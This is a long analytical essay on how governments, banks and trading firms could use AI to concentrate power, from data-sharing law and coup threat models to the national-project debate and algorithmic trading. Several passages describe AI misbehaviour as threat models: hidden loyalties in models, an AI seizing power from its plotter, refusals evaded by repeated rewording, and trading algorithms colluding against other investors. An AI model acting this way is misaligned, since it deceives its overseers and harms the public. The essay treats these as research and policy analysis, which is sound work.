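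OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Financial Services on 10 September, with Morgan Stanley and Evercore as design partners. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Targets the Work Junior Bankers Do* explains that OpenAI licenses and hosts several commercial datasets itself, while Anthropic connects Claude to each data owner's own system. Anthropic's approach leaves data owners with more control, because they can cut the connection. In 2025 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was also paying more than 100 former investment bankers $150 an hour to build financial models for training its AI.

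PYMNTS argues that banks have the stronger bargaining position with AI developers, and for raw records that seems right. Nobody else has those records, privacy law gives banks a good excuse to refuse to share them, and banks can switch between several strong models. Banks have less leverage over expertise, because employees take it with them when they resign. A developer also needs only a few willing partners, and each bank has to worry that a rival will get a better tool by agreeing. Some banks also have business reasons to stay on good terms with developers. Goldman Sachs is a partner in Anthropic's venture to sell Claude to midsize companies, and investment banks earn fees when AI developers list their shares.

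### US law on joining government records

The Privacy Act of 1974 forbids a federal agency to disclose a person's record, even to another agency, unless the person consents in writing or an exception applies. Staff inside an agency may see a record if they need it for their work. An agency may also share records for a "routine use" described in a notice that the agency itself writes and publishes. The act covers only citizens and permanent residents.

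On 20 March 2025 Trump signed an order against "information silos". According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), the order directs agency heads to give federal officials full and prompt access to unclassified records and to let agencies consolidate them. It also seeks data from every state programme that receives federal money. The stated aim is to find waste and fraud, a real problem that matching records can help to solve. POGO, a watchdog group, argues that the order weakens the protections that keep officials from misusing the data.

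An executive order can't repeal a statute, and *Stopping Waste, Fraud, and Abuse by Eliminating Information Silos* requires access only "to the maximum extent consistent with law". The lawsuits have been about how much access the law allows.

The government's clearest defeat concerns the Office of Personnel Management, which keeps files on federal workers and job applicants. Between 20 January and 6 March 2025, it gave 20 people from Trump's Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) access to at least 14 systems, nearly always with administrator powers. Judge Denise Cote ruled on 20 October 2026 that this broke the Privacy Act, because officials had shown no need for the access and had ignored their own security rules. One senior adviser got access in January 2025 but did not finish the required security training until April 2026, according to Biometric Update's *U.S. judge finds DOGE access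 to federal personnel data violated privacy law*.

The ruling came 21 months after the access began, although Cote had issued a preliminary injunction in June 2025. By October 2026 many DOGE staff had left the government. MeriTalk's *Judge Rules OPM Violated Privacy Act by Giving DOGE Broad Access* reports that OPM found no evidence that they had copied the data out, but OPM was investigating itself. Cote wrote that even good safeguards depend on "the fidelity of those entrusted to observe and enforce them".

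The judge has not yet decided on a remedy. The workers want the court to order any extracted data deleted, according to FedScoop's *OPM illegally shared millions of employee records with DOGE, federal judge rules*. The case concerned access rather than AI training, and deleting a copied table is easy. If an agency had trained a model on the table, a judge would also have to order the agency to destroy or retrain the model.

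The government has done better in a case over SAVE, a system that checks immigration status. In 2025 the administration added Social Security records to the system, extended it to native-born citizens and allowed bulk searches so that states could check their voter rolls. The League of Women Voters, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and several individuals sued that September, and a district judge threw out the changes in June 2026. CBS News' *Supreme Court allows Trump administration to use SAVE database* reports that the Court voted six to three on 25 September to let the expanded system run while the appeal continues.

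The majority thought the government would probably win because a 1996 law lets the Department of Homeland Security request citizenship information from other agencies. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson objected that the Court was interpreting provisions it had never considered, without full briefing or argument. In *SupCo greenlights national citizenship database ahead of midterms*, Reichmann also describes a separate "data lake" at the immigration service that combines biometric, tax, employment and medical records. That collection would be more useful than SAVE for an AI system that targets people.

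The Supreme Court had already let DOGE staff see Social Security records in June 2025 while another case went on. So the Privacy Act has stopped some careless access, but much less of the sharing that the government can base on another statute. Enforcing the Act is also slow compared with copying a database, which an agency can do in an afternoon.

### European law and bank secrecy

The EU's stricter General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to have a legal basis for using personal data and generally bars them from reusing it for a purpose incompatible with the original one. In 2020 a court in The Hague stopped SyRI, a Dutch government system that combined tax, benefit and other records to predict welfare fraud. The court relied on the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights, and found that the public couldn't check how the system reached its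 conclusions. National security falls outside the GDPR, so intelligence services can use personal data in ways that welfare offices can't.

The GDPR doesn't cover anonymous data. Ostroukhov and colleagues call Revolut's data "fully anonymised" but also describe each history as "pseudonymised". Pseudonymised data replaces names with codes, and it remains personal data for a company that can still link the codes to people. It takes few purchases to single somebody out, so a regulator might reasonably ask which description is correct. The EU's data protection authorities said in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data may not be anonymous either, if people can extract the data from it.

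Bank secrecy restricts banks more than it restricts governments. Swiss bankers can go to prison for revealing clients' affairs. American banks must let customers opt out before sharing their personal information with most outside companies, with exceptions for firms that provide services to the bank, which can include an AI supplier. The US Bank Secrecy Act requires banks to report suspicious customers to the government. The Supreme Court ruled in 1976 that the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches does not cover a customer's records at a bank. Congress responded in 1978 with a law that usually requires federal agencies to notify customers before obtaining their records, with exceptions for intelligence work.

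Some countries now encourage banks to share customer information. In April 2024 Singapore's central bank opened COSMIC, a platform on which six large banks can warn one another about customers who show signs of financial crime. The law limits this sharing to three kinds of risk, including the financing of weapons of mass destruction.

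## Why might a government use AI to concentrate power?

A government with tax, health and border records on its whole population still needs people to choose the targets, sign the orders and make the arrests. Many governments have legal powers that they seldom use because they can't afford the staff, and some of the people they do employ will leak, stall or refuse. AI that could do the work would remove both limits.

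*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research institute Forethought, describes the danger that a small group could seize power by using AI in place of the people it would otherwise need. Such a coup could be a sudden military takeover, or an elected leader could gradually remove the checks on his power until he can dismiss the legislature.

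The argument concerns AI much stronger than today's, which would surpass the best human experts at designing weapons, hacking, planning and persuading, and could control robots well enough to replace soldiers. OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra suggest that the hacking ability is arriving early. No army has robots that could replace its infantry, so much of the argument is still a forecast.

### Loyal staff, hidden loyalties and exclusive access

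Even a dictator needs soldiers to follow orders, officials to carry out decrees, and workers to keep working. A leader who replaced them with AI systems that obeyed only him would not need to win their support before a coup or keep it afterwards. Strikes would achieve little if machines could do the strikers' jobs, and he could eventually do without his own allies.

A democracy would not knowingly buy robot soldiers that follow illegal orders, but it might end up with them under pressure. In one of Forethought's scenarios, tension with a rival power leads an army to buy robot soldiers in a hurry. The head of state insists that they follow his orders because he commands the armed forces. The engineers train the robots to obey both him and the law, without settling which comes first when the two conflict, and the robots then carry out some illegal orders.

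It is hard to write a rule for when a military robot should refuse an order. If a president and a supreme court disagree about what is legal, a robot built to follow the law has to act on one interpretation or the other. Many people would rather not leave that decision to a machine, but the obvious alternative is a machine that obeys its commander. The Pentagon's "all lawful uses" clause raises a milder version of the problem, because it lets the military judge what is lawful. Its defenders can reasonably reply that an elected government should make that judgement rather than a software company. But today the officers who receive an order also judge whether it is lawful, and AI that replaced them would need some instruction on when to refuse.

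An AI system could also have a hidden loyalty, appearing to serve the institution that uses it while working for someone else. Davidson and his co-authors worry most about the heads of AI companies, though an official or a foreign government could also be responsible. Researchers have already trained experimental models to conceal their aims, but these deceptions are crude and easy to find. Hiding one in a leading model today would take so much technical work that colleagues would probably notice. They would be less likely to notice if AI did most of the development, because fewer people would see each step and one corrupted system could help build the next. An army might test such a system carefully and still miss the hidden loyalty, especially if the developer was far ahead of every outside expert.

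Exclusive access to the best AI would be dangerous even if no army used robots. Forethought expects rising costs to reduce the number of developers, and the remaining ones to keep their AI's most powerful abilities private. Within a project, executives or senior officials might demand unrestricted use while ordinary employees lost access. A president with a huge private staff of AI strategists, lawyers and propagandists could win elections by wide margins, prosecute opponents selectively and find loopholes in the constitution.

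Forethought calculates that by 2030 one AI company could run 1 billion to 10 billion copies of a human-level system, each working about five times as many hours as a person. This relies on a guess that AI will be as efficient as the human brain. But even a thousandth of that labor would equal the work of 5 million to 50 million people, more than the roughly 2 million civilians who work for the US federal government.

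Developers already reserve their models' strongest hacking abilities for vetted customers, and Forethought recommends something similar, starting with the people who defend critical systems. Forethought strongly opposes giving a dangerous ability to only one person or body. If several vetted organisations have the ability, they can watch one another, and it still isn't available to everyone.

### How much protection do refusals give?

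In December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. Commanders later testified that he had ordered them to drag lawmakers out. They didn't, and the lawmakers voted within hours to end martial law.

A simple calculation shows why it helps if an illegal order needs many people. Suppose it needs *n* people, each refuses with probability *p*, they decide independently, and one refusal is enough to stop it. Then:

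chance that nobody refuses = (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each person has a 0.5 per cent chance of refusing an order that needs 1,000 people, the chance that nobody refuses is 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.7 per cent. If AI did most of the work and the order needed only 20 people, the chance would be 0.995²⁰, or about 90 per cent. The leader would be less likely to meet a refusal because the order would depend on fewer people, even if they were no more loyal.

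However, people don't decide independently. Soldiers watch what other soldiers do, and Forethought notes that coups often succeed because they look certain to succeed. Suppose that in nine coups out of ten the plotters convince everyone that they will succeed, so nobody refuses, and that in the tenth each person has a 5 per cent chance of refusing. The average refusal rate is still 0.5 per cent, but the results are very different from those if people decided independently.

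| Assumption | Nobody refuses, 1,000 people | Nobody refuses, 20 people |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, 0.5% refuse | 0.7% | 90% |
| Independent, 5% refuse | Almost zero | 36% |
| Refusals cluster, 0.5% on average | 90% | 94% |

When people tend to refuse or comply together, it makes little difference whether an order needs 1,000 people or 20. The simple calculation therefore overstates how much a large staff protects a country, and how much protection would be lost if AI shrank that staff. AI might do more damage by making people's decisions less independent. In another Forethought scenario, most officers take advice from the same AI system, and plotters hack it and use it to tell every officer at once that the coup has already succeeded.

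The calculation also assumes that one refusal is enough to stop a plan. In October 1973 President Richard Nixon ordered his attorney general to fire the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general refused and resigned, his deputy also refused, and the next official in line carried out the order. With 1,000 people and a refusal rate of 0.5 per cent, five would refuse on average, and a plan that could survive nine refusals would go ahead about 97 per cent of the time. But the 1973 refusals caused an outcry that helped end Nixon's presidency, so a refusal can matter even when it doesn't stop the order.

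Copies of one AI model are less independent of one another than soldiers are. If one copy obeys an illegal order, most of the others probably will too, so a thousand copies offer little more protection against such an order than one. By the same logic, if the model reliably refused illegal orders, every copy would refuse them. The outcome would depend heavily on who trains the model and how well it keeps refusing when users try to get around its refusals. Even a model that refuses most forbidden requests, as Astra did in OpenAI's tests, can fail against someone who keeps rewording a request, because that person needs to succeed only once.

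### Would a ruler trust the AI?

A plotter who relies on AI has to believe that it will obey him at the decisive moment, and in 2026 nobody can verify that about a frontier model. This may be the best reason to doubt that an AI-enabled coup is close. A reader in the LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups* argues that a plotter would have to give AI the means to seize power and could not easily use people to control it at the same time, so an AI system with its own goals could very easily seize power for itself. The reader adds that if the AI did hand power back to the plotter, it would be a sign that efforts to make AI obey people were working.

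Forethought's report accepts much of this objection. It says that a coup with deceptive AI might well succeed at first, and that the AI might later take power from the leader, which would not help the citizens. Distrust restrains only people who see the danger, and a leader who expects prison if he loses office may take the risk anyway. The objection is strongest for a sudden coup with robot soldiers, where one failure could ruin the plan. A leader who removes checks on his power slowly can test AI on small tasks and correct its mistakes.

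Rivals with similar models would also make a coup harder. If courts, opposition parties and other companies all have strong AI, they can uncover plots and answer propaganda. Forethought agrees that the risk is much higher when one project is far ahead. No project was far ahead in late 2026, when several companies had models of similar ability and DeepSeek's open model was less than a year behind.

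If a government's opponents have similar models, that mainly reduces the danger from exclusive access. A president whose army consists of machines that obey him doesn't need better models than the opposition has. A lead of a few months could also become decisive if AI began to speed up its own development, though nobody knows whether that would happen quickly enough to matter.

Armies test equipment carefully, and mature democracies rarely have military coups because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect their colleagues to be loyal too. Many sceptics will therefore doubt that any army would automate so far. But plotters don't need the whole army. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, and some needed only a few battalions to keep other units from intervening. An army that automated a few key units under pressure from a rival could therefore create the danger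 long before it replaced most of its soldiers.

One of Forethought's reasons for optimism looks weaker after 2026. Forethought hoped that limits in contracts with AI companies would last, because a government can't change a supplier's terms by itself. But the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic showed that a government can punish or replace the supplier.

### When a state lives on AI revenue

A government could also stop serving its citizens without overthrowing anything, if it no longer needed their money. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make this argument in The Intelligence Curse, a series of essays. They think that states and companies look after ordinary people because people bring in revenue and can threaten their hold on power. Advanced AI could weaken both reasons:

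1. AI does most jobs more cheaply than people, so wages fall and governments collect less income tax.
2. Governments live instead on taxes from AI companies and from the firms that use AI.
3. Spending on schools, health and fair courts no longer raises much revenue, so governments have less reason to pay for them.
4. People without wages or scarce skills have little to bargain with when they object.

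Drago and Laine compare this future to that of a rentier state, which relies more on oil or minerals than on taxing its people. Company taxes made up 11.5 per cent of government revenue in the average rich country in 2022, while oil provides about 30 per cent in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia. They would see a shift towards the oil states' figures as a warning sign. No such shift is visible in the United States, where taxes on people's incomes and wages still bring in more than four-fifths of federal revenue.

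The history of oil states supports only part of the argument. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person, a little over $8,000 a year between 1995 and 2014, and each had been ruled by one autocrat since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths among young children fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births in Oman, and from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog attribute the difference to the threats the rulers faced, since an autocrat who fears a revolt has a reason to buy support with public services. Drago and Laine reply that advanced AI would remove this reason, because surveillance and cheap drones would let a ruler put down a revolt instead.

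Norway kept its democracy and put its oil money into a public fund now worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person. It already had honest officials and working courts when it found the oil. Drago and Laine cite research that found most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, while those that were already fairly democratic did not. However, in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries from 1800 to 2006 and found that oil and minerals did not generally make them more authoritarian.

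Pensioners are another reason to doubt the revenue argument. They pay much less tax than workers, yet rich democracies spend heavily on them, largely because they vote. This suggests that real elections can protect people who contribute little money. So the argument is most worrying where elections are already weak, or where a democracy's leader has found another way to control the vote.

### Losing influence without a coup

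*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control even if nobody tried to take it from them. Citizens influence a state openly by voting, but they also influence it because it needs them to pay taxes, staff the police and army, and write and interpret the laws. Kulveit and colleagues think the second kind of influence may matter more, and that people underrate it because every modern state has had it.

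A state could lose this dependence through a series of reasonable decisions. Politicians might ask AI which laws to pass, then let it draft them, and later rely on it to explain existing law. Ministries would adopt it because it works day and night, costs less than officials and doesn't take bribes. Crime might fall and services improve. But citizens would find it harder to understand or challenge decisions, and officials might need another AI system to review them. Elections would continue but have less and less effect on what the state did.

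Kulveit and colleagues argue that when other parts of society try to correct a state that has gone wrong, they can move the problem somewhere else. If AI takes most jobs, a government could tax the owners of AI and pay everyone an income. This would solve the economic problem, but citizens would then depend on the state for money, while the state would no longer depend on them for taxes. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan to stop this process. They suggest watching for early signs, such as increasingly complex laws and a growing role for AI in courts, policymaking and the security forces.

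The argument is hard to test, because a paperwork tool and the first step towards losing control could look the same. According to *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), such scenarios all assume that AI keeps advancing without interruption while people lose influence. That is a lot to assume about a slow process, because voters have time to notice and object. Interruptions do happen. In 2026 the US government took two models offline and OpenAI held back parts of Astra's development, but both did so because of worries about hacking. A law that few people can understand causes no emergency, so it may never give anyone a reason to intervene.

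### The race between states

Governments that see these dangers may still feel they can't wait. Two rival states might both prefer to introduce military AI slowly, but each would be worse off if it moved slowly while the other hurried, so each has a reason to hurry. Kulveit and colleagues quote the claim that when states compete, "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people".

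AI could give a government a great deal of power. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers the possibility that AI could improve itself so quickly that the first project to reach human-level AI (AGI) would become, in effect, a world government. It also lists other outcomes, including one in which progress hits obstacles and rivals soon catch up. Even a government that thinks the extreme outcome is unlikely could fear that someone else will achieve it first.

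A larger lead lets a country develop AI more carefully. If CAISI's estimate is right and the United States is about eight months ahead of China, it could spend four months on extra safety tests and still be first, which it couldn't do with a one-month lead. Speeding up now might therefore allow more caution later, as Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) points out, provided that China doesn't speed up in response. Theft of the model's weights would wipe out most of the lead in a day.

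Competition between states also makes it easier to concentrate power at home. A leader can cite a foreign threat to justify classifying a project, shortening its tests or insisting that weapons obey him directly. Forethought expects less scrutiny during wars and emergencies. The D.C. Circuit provided some evidence for this in 2026, when it excused the Pentagon's failure to give Anthropic notice because war with Iran had begun.

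### The case for one government project

Some people conclude that the state should run frontier AI development itself. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case in 2024 in "The Project", chapter IV of *Situational Awareness*. He predicted that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, and compared it to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb. Researchers would not have to become government employees. Developers and cloud companies could work under defence contracts, as Boeing does, or merge in a way that was voluntary only in name.

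Security is his most convincing argument. A company can't easily defend itself against a foreign intelligence service that has made stealing its weights a priority. He thinks this defence would take vetted staff, secure buildings and protection for the data centres that only a state can provide. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a finding by RAND, an American research organisation, that stopping such theft may be impossible without government help. The paper also notes that in 2024 a US congressional commission on China called for a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI.

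Aschenbrenner also wants to end the race between American companies. If one developer pauses to fix a safety problem, the others can overtake it, whereas a single project could use some of its lead over China to be careful. The project could also pool the companies' chips. If three equal developers combined theirs, a training run could use three times the compute. Compute for frontier models has grown about fivefold a year, so this would be a one-time gain worth about eight months of growth.

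His last argument is that if AI becomes the most powerful weapon in the world, an elected government should control it, because a company's chief executive might otherwise be able to overthrow the state. He trusts American institutions more than company boards because courts, laws and generals who refuse illegal orders have restrained the government for generations.

Cassel reports in *Sam Altman wonders* that Altman said "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", which would presumably include his company. Altman may not think such a project likely, however, and he stresses close partnership between governments and companies. He was still recommending cooperation in September 2026, when he called the government's voluntary review of Astra a "productive process", according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026).

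Others favour public ownership because they don't want a few companies to decide what AI is for. The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders, who were among those calling for nationalisation in 2026, have long argued for "public AI", which governments would build as a public service and voters could hold to account. Public ownership could also spread the profits, as Norway's fund does with oil. But a state that owned the AI industry would rely even less on taxing its citizens, so by Drago and Laine's reasoning nationalisation could cause the problem it was meant to solve. Much would depend on whether the country already had institutions like Norway's.

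### The case against one government project

The main objection to a single project is that whoever captured it would control all of the strongest AI. Forethought's note on one Western project argues that competing developers have both the skill and the motive to expose one another's misconduct. They also have to sell their best systems to stay in business, which gives many people access to strong AI. A single project would face neither pressure. It would also work more closely with the president, and the state would be less able to act as an independent check on it. A hidden loyalty would be harder to find too, since the only experts able to look for one would work for the project. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, has also argued against a state takeover.

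Aschenbrenner's argument about institutions relies on generals who refuse illegal orders, and AI that replaced their subordinates would weaken that protection. He is right that a chief executive with the same systems would be under even fewer restraints, so leaving everything to companies doesn't solve the problem either. But it doesn't follow that the state should own the only project, because the government can regulate several companies and buy from all of them.

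The security argument also has limits. A single project would have fewer systems to protect and more money to protect them, but it would attract more determined attacks, perhaps before its defences were ready. The government could instead give several companies the same protection or require them to pay for it. A merger also might not increase the American lead, because China might centralise its own development in response and a large bureaucracy might waste the extra eight months of compute.

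Forethought describes its note as rough and says it is very unclear whether centralising AI development would be good or bad. It guesses that centralising would probably do harm by concentrating power. It also puts the chance of catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals below 10 per cent. Someone who thinks that risk is much higher, and that only a single project would slow down, could accept all of Forethought's other points and still want a single project.

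They also reject Aschenbrenner's claim that a government project is inevitable. High costs will reduce the number of developers, but if AGI earned more than twice what it cost to train, two projects could split the market and both make money. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* argues that a single secret project makes sense when a technology depends on one difficult step that a state can keep from its rivals. Advanced AI, like most military technologies, may be closer to a general ingredient in thousands of products. A government doesn't need to control a whole industry to keep its own weapons secret.

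By December 2026 the United States was working with several AI companies through contracts and had not merged any of them. This is closer to the looser, Boeing-like version of Aschenbrenner's forecast than to the Manhattan Project version, but his deadline is still a year or two away.

Forethought suggests designs in between. A central project could do only the initial training and safety tests, then give many companies access to models close to its best, which they would adapt and sell. Alternatively, several companies could train their own models but need a central body's approval to train a much larger one. Forethought doubts that rules alone would restrain a central project for long, because the people in charge could abandon them, whereas competition between companies doesn't depend on their restraint.

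Having several AI companies doesn't protect against every abuse. An illegal order that needs 1,000 soldiers can fail because a few refuse, but a government that wants an AI model without limits needs only one willing supplier. If each of eight companies had an independent 50 per cent chance of refusing, the chance of all eight refusing would be about 0.4 per cent. After Anthropic refused, the Pentagon turned to other suppliers. Companies that refuse are still useful because they, or a court or legislature they supply, can use their systems to examine what the government is doing.

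## Why might a bank or trading firm build risky AI?

A trading firm has a simpler motive than a government. It wants to forecast prices better than its rivals, and that competition pushes it to spend more on AI and keep quiet about what it has built. Banks mostly want to save money and keep hackers out, and they also earn interest and fees from the companies that build AI.

### Why trading firms keep spending

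A forecast is worth most to a firm when no other firm has it. Suppose a model predicts that a share trading at $10.00 will soon be worth $10.10. If only one firm knows this, it can buy gradually without moving the price much. If a rival finds out, the two bid against each other, and the price rises before either has bought many shares.

In 1985 the economist Albert Kyle built a simple model of a market in which one trader knows what an asset is worth and everyone else has to guess from the flow of orders. Other economists have since extended it to several informed traders. If *n* of them compete, each one's average profit is proportional to:

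1 ÷ ((*n* + 1) × √*n*)

A lone trader earns 0.50 by this formula. If a second trader learns the same thing, each earns 0.24, and with ten traders each earns 0.03. A leak to one rival costs the first firm more than half its profit, so it has good reason to guard its models.

Firms also have a reason to outspend each other. Suppose two equal firms compete for $10 billion a year in trading profits, and either can spend an extra $2 billion a year on chips. A firm that expands alone takes $8 billion of the profits. If both expand, their forecasts improve equally and they still split the profits evenly. The table gives each firm's yearly profit after paying for the extra chips.

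| | Firm B holds back | Firm B expands |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A holds back | A: $5bn, B: $5bn | A: $2bn, B: $6bn |
| Firm A expands | A: $6bn, B: $2bn | A: $3bn, B: $3bn |

Whatever B does, A earns more by expanding, and the same is true for B. Both therefore expand and earn $3 billion each, although they would have earned $5 billion each if both had held back. They can't easily agree to hold back. Competition law generally forbids such deals between rivals, and because each firm hides its work, neither could check that the other was keeping its word.

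The result depends on the price of chips. If the expansion cost $4 billion, both firms would do better not to expand. The table also holds total profits fixed, though better forecasts could let firms trade in markets they now avoid.

Trading firms have been through a similar race over speed. According to Hindustan Times, they built ever faster microwave networks to trade within milliseconds, until physical limits left little to gain. Alex Gerko of XTX dismissed that race as wasteful, and his firm lobbied for "speed bumps", tiny delays that reduce the reward for being fastest. It is hard to think of an equivalent for chips. XTX's British revenue rose 44 per cent in 2025 while its profit rose 33 per cent, so its costs grew faster than its revenue. Either a race for chips or large bonuses could explain this.

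A race also discourages testing, because a firm that spends three more months checking a model gives its rivals three months to get ahead. Trading software can do a lot of damage quickly. Knight Capital, an American trading firm, lost about $440 million in 45 minutes in August 2012 after incorrectly installing new software that did not learn from data.

### Can trading algorithms collude?

Economists have also asked whether learning algorithms might harm other investors while working exactly as their owners intended. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated a market in which two algorithms traded against each other without being able to communicate. Each period went like this:

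1. Both algorithms learned the true value of an asset, and each chose one of 15 order sizes.
2. A "noise trader", who stands for people trading for unrelated reasons, added a random order.
3. A market maker saw only the combined order and set the price.
4. Investors who ignore news and respond only to the price placed their own orders.
5. Each algorithm received its profit and updated its strategy.

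The algorithms used Q-learning, a basic form of reinforcement learning. Each kept a table of how well every order size had paid in every situation, 46,500 entries in all. A situation consisted of the last price, the asset's last value and its current value. After each trade the algorithm changed one entry:

new estimate = 0.99 × old estimate + 0.01 × (profit + 0.95 × best estimate for the next situation)

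The algorithms chose orders at random at first, then increasingly chose whichever had the highest estimate. Dou and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each market they studied, and ended a session only when neither algorithm's strategy had changed for a million periods.

When there was little random trading and many investors ignored the news, the algorithms placed smaller orders than competing traders would and earned about 10 per cent more. A perfect cartel of two traders in a similar market would earn 12.5 per cent more. The algorithms kept their orders small through a kind of punishment. After a large unexpected price move, which might mean that one of them had traded too aggressively, both traded aggressively for about two periods before returning to small orders. When the researchers hid the last price from them, the extra profit disappeared.

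With a lot of random trading, the algorithms still earned too much, but for a different reason. Large orders sometimes lose heavily by bad luck. An algorithm that suffers such a loss rarely places that order again, so it doesn't learn that the loss was luck. After a lucky win, it keeps placing the order and eventually corrects its mistake. Both algorithms therefore end up trading too cautiously, which raises both their profits. Dou and colleagues call this collusion by "artificial stupidity".

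The algorithms profit at other investors' expense. In the quieter market, each algorithm earned about 54 per period in the model's units, while the investors who ignored news, such as amateurs who trade from price charts, lost about 108. Prices also reflected the asset's true value less accurately.

The biggest doubt about the study is how long the sessions took to settle, which was between 20 million and 50 billion periods. At one trade a second, in a market open six and a half hours a day, 20 million periods would take more than three years and 50 billion about 8,500. Yang (2025), commenting on the study in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, also doubts that firms have enough data or that market conditions stay the same for long enough.

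Dou and colleagues reply that hedge funds train such systems in simulated markets, where a powerful server can finish an experiment in hours. But a firm's simulator relies on the firm's guess about how its rivals behave, so habits learned there might not last against the real ones. Newer algorithms also learn faster. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, found that algorithms setting shop prices could reach a collusive outcome within 50,000 periods, and that in 36 per cent of simulations they had learned punishments that made a brief price cut unprofitable.

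The extra profit generally shrank as Dou and colleagues raised the number of algorithms from two to nine. Many more than nine professional traders deal in a heavily traded share, though some specialised markets have only a few.

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion" because colluding means making a secret agreement, and these algorithms made none. Competition law is mostly consistent with his view because it targets agreements, so firms whose algorithms behaved this way might break no law, even though the investors would lose the same amount of money.

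*Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026) tests whether trading algorithms that collude would punish a cheat. Tran and Yu copied a running market, made one trader in the copy trade more aggressively for one period, and compared its rival's behaviour in the two versions. In their main trading test, the Q-learning rival didn't react at all, and cheating was profitable. This agrees with Dou and colleagues, who found no punishment in markets where few investors ignore the news, because Tran and Yu's market has no such investors. Among the language models they tested, GPT-5.5 with reasoning switched on traded almost exactly as a competitive trader should.

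*Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes* (Koulouris and Campajola, 2026) did find punishment with more modern deep-learning agents. Two agents each had to sell 100 units of the same asset within ten periods. Fast selling pushes the price down for both, so they do best together if both sell slowly. All ten pairs learned to sell at a lower cost than competing traders would. The researchers then made one agent open with a trade that exploited the other's slow selling. The other sold faster over the next four periods, and in every run this cost the first agent more than it had gained. However, the market had almost no random price movement, so an agent could easily detect its rival's trades from the price alone.

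So collusion by punishment seems to need prices with little noise, which real markets seldom have, while collusion by excessive caution can occur when prices are noisy. Dou and colleagues warn that one possible remedy, limiting an algorithm's memory, might prevent the punishment but make the caution worse. None of these experiments looked for either effect in records of real trades.

### When many firms use the same model

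Secrecy benefits everyone else in one way, since firms with private models tend to make different mistakes. If 100 firms each misjudge a share and place a wrong order of $10 million, and their mistakes are independent, many of the orders cancel out, leaving a typical net order of about $100 million (10 million × √100). If all the firms use the same model and make the same mistake, the net order is $1 billion. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) makes the similar point that a market that copes well with random errors may not cope with shared ones.

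The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which monitors risks to the financial system for the G20 countries, warned in November 2024 that common models and data could make firms' trading, lending and pricing move together, as Investment Executive reported. A year later it named specialised hardware as another source of this risk, according to Insurance Journal (2025). The US Federal Reserve likewise warned in its November 2026 stability report that similar models could synchronise trading and make prices swing more during a crisis. In a New York Fed survey published with the report, 20 of 23 market participants named some AI-related risk, up from half in the spring, though many probably had overpriced technology shares in mind. Mint covered both the report and the survey in *AI stocks face correction risk as US Fed flags Big Tech debt* (2026).

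These warnings are forecasts, and the FSB conceded in 2024 that it had little data on how firms use AI. The closest precedent is from August 2007, when several hedge funds with similar statistical strategies lost heavily within days while the wider stock market barely moved. One Goldman Sachs fund lost about 30 per cent in a week. Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo, who studied the episode, thought a large fund had probably sold in a hurry and pushed down the prices of shares the others also held. The funds had all learned from much the same data, though they had not bought a model from the same supplier.

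Borrowing made those losses worse, because a fund that trades with borrowed money has to sell when prices fall. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) describes a significant rise in hedge funds' borrowing to trade shares. Private models like XTX's are less likely to cause shared mistakes than the general models that banks and smaller funds buy from a few developers.

### Banks and Mythos

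As a partner in Project Glasswing, JPMorgan Chase got access to Anthropic's Mythos model before the public. Partners could use it to find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had an equally capable model. Britain's AI Security Institute found that Mythos could find and exploit flaws on its own and carry out multi-stage attacks, so a bank would want to use it for defense before facing attackers who have it.

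Banks have more to gain from sharing in security than in trading. They pay one another all day and rely on much of the same software, so when JPMorgan prompts a repair to a shared program, the repair also protects its competitors. But early access to a powerful Anthropic model gives JPMorgan a head start in fixing flaws in its own code, over banks that have to wait. JPMorgan could use the model but did not control it, because Anthropic kept the weights and could end the access.

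Banks abroad were in a weaker position because the US government at one point restricted Mythos to American nationals. *AI cyber risk now top concern for global financial system, warns FSB* (Seers, 2026) reports that Andrew Bailey, the FSB chair and governor of the Bank of England, wrote to G20 finance ministers in August that safe model release "on a global basis" should be a priority. His letter concerned countries in general, but a British bank that runs the same software as JPMorgan needs the same repairs. Bailey also said that many countries lacked systems for managing the deployment of advanced models, which gives Washington an argument for delaying their access.

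A less scrupulous firm could make money from a hacking model. In 2016 the security company MedSec found flaws in St. Jude Medical's heart devices and told the investment firm Muddy Waters about them. Muddy Waters bet that St. Jude's shares would fall, published the findings, and shared the profit with MedSec. The shares fell about 5 per cent on the day of publication, and US regulators later confirmed that the devices had weaknesses.

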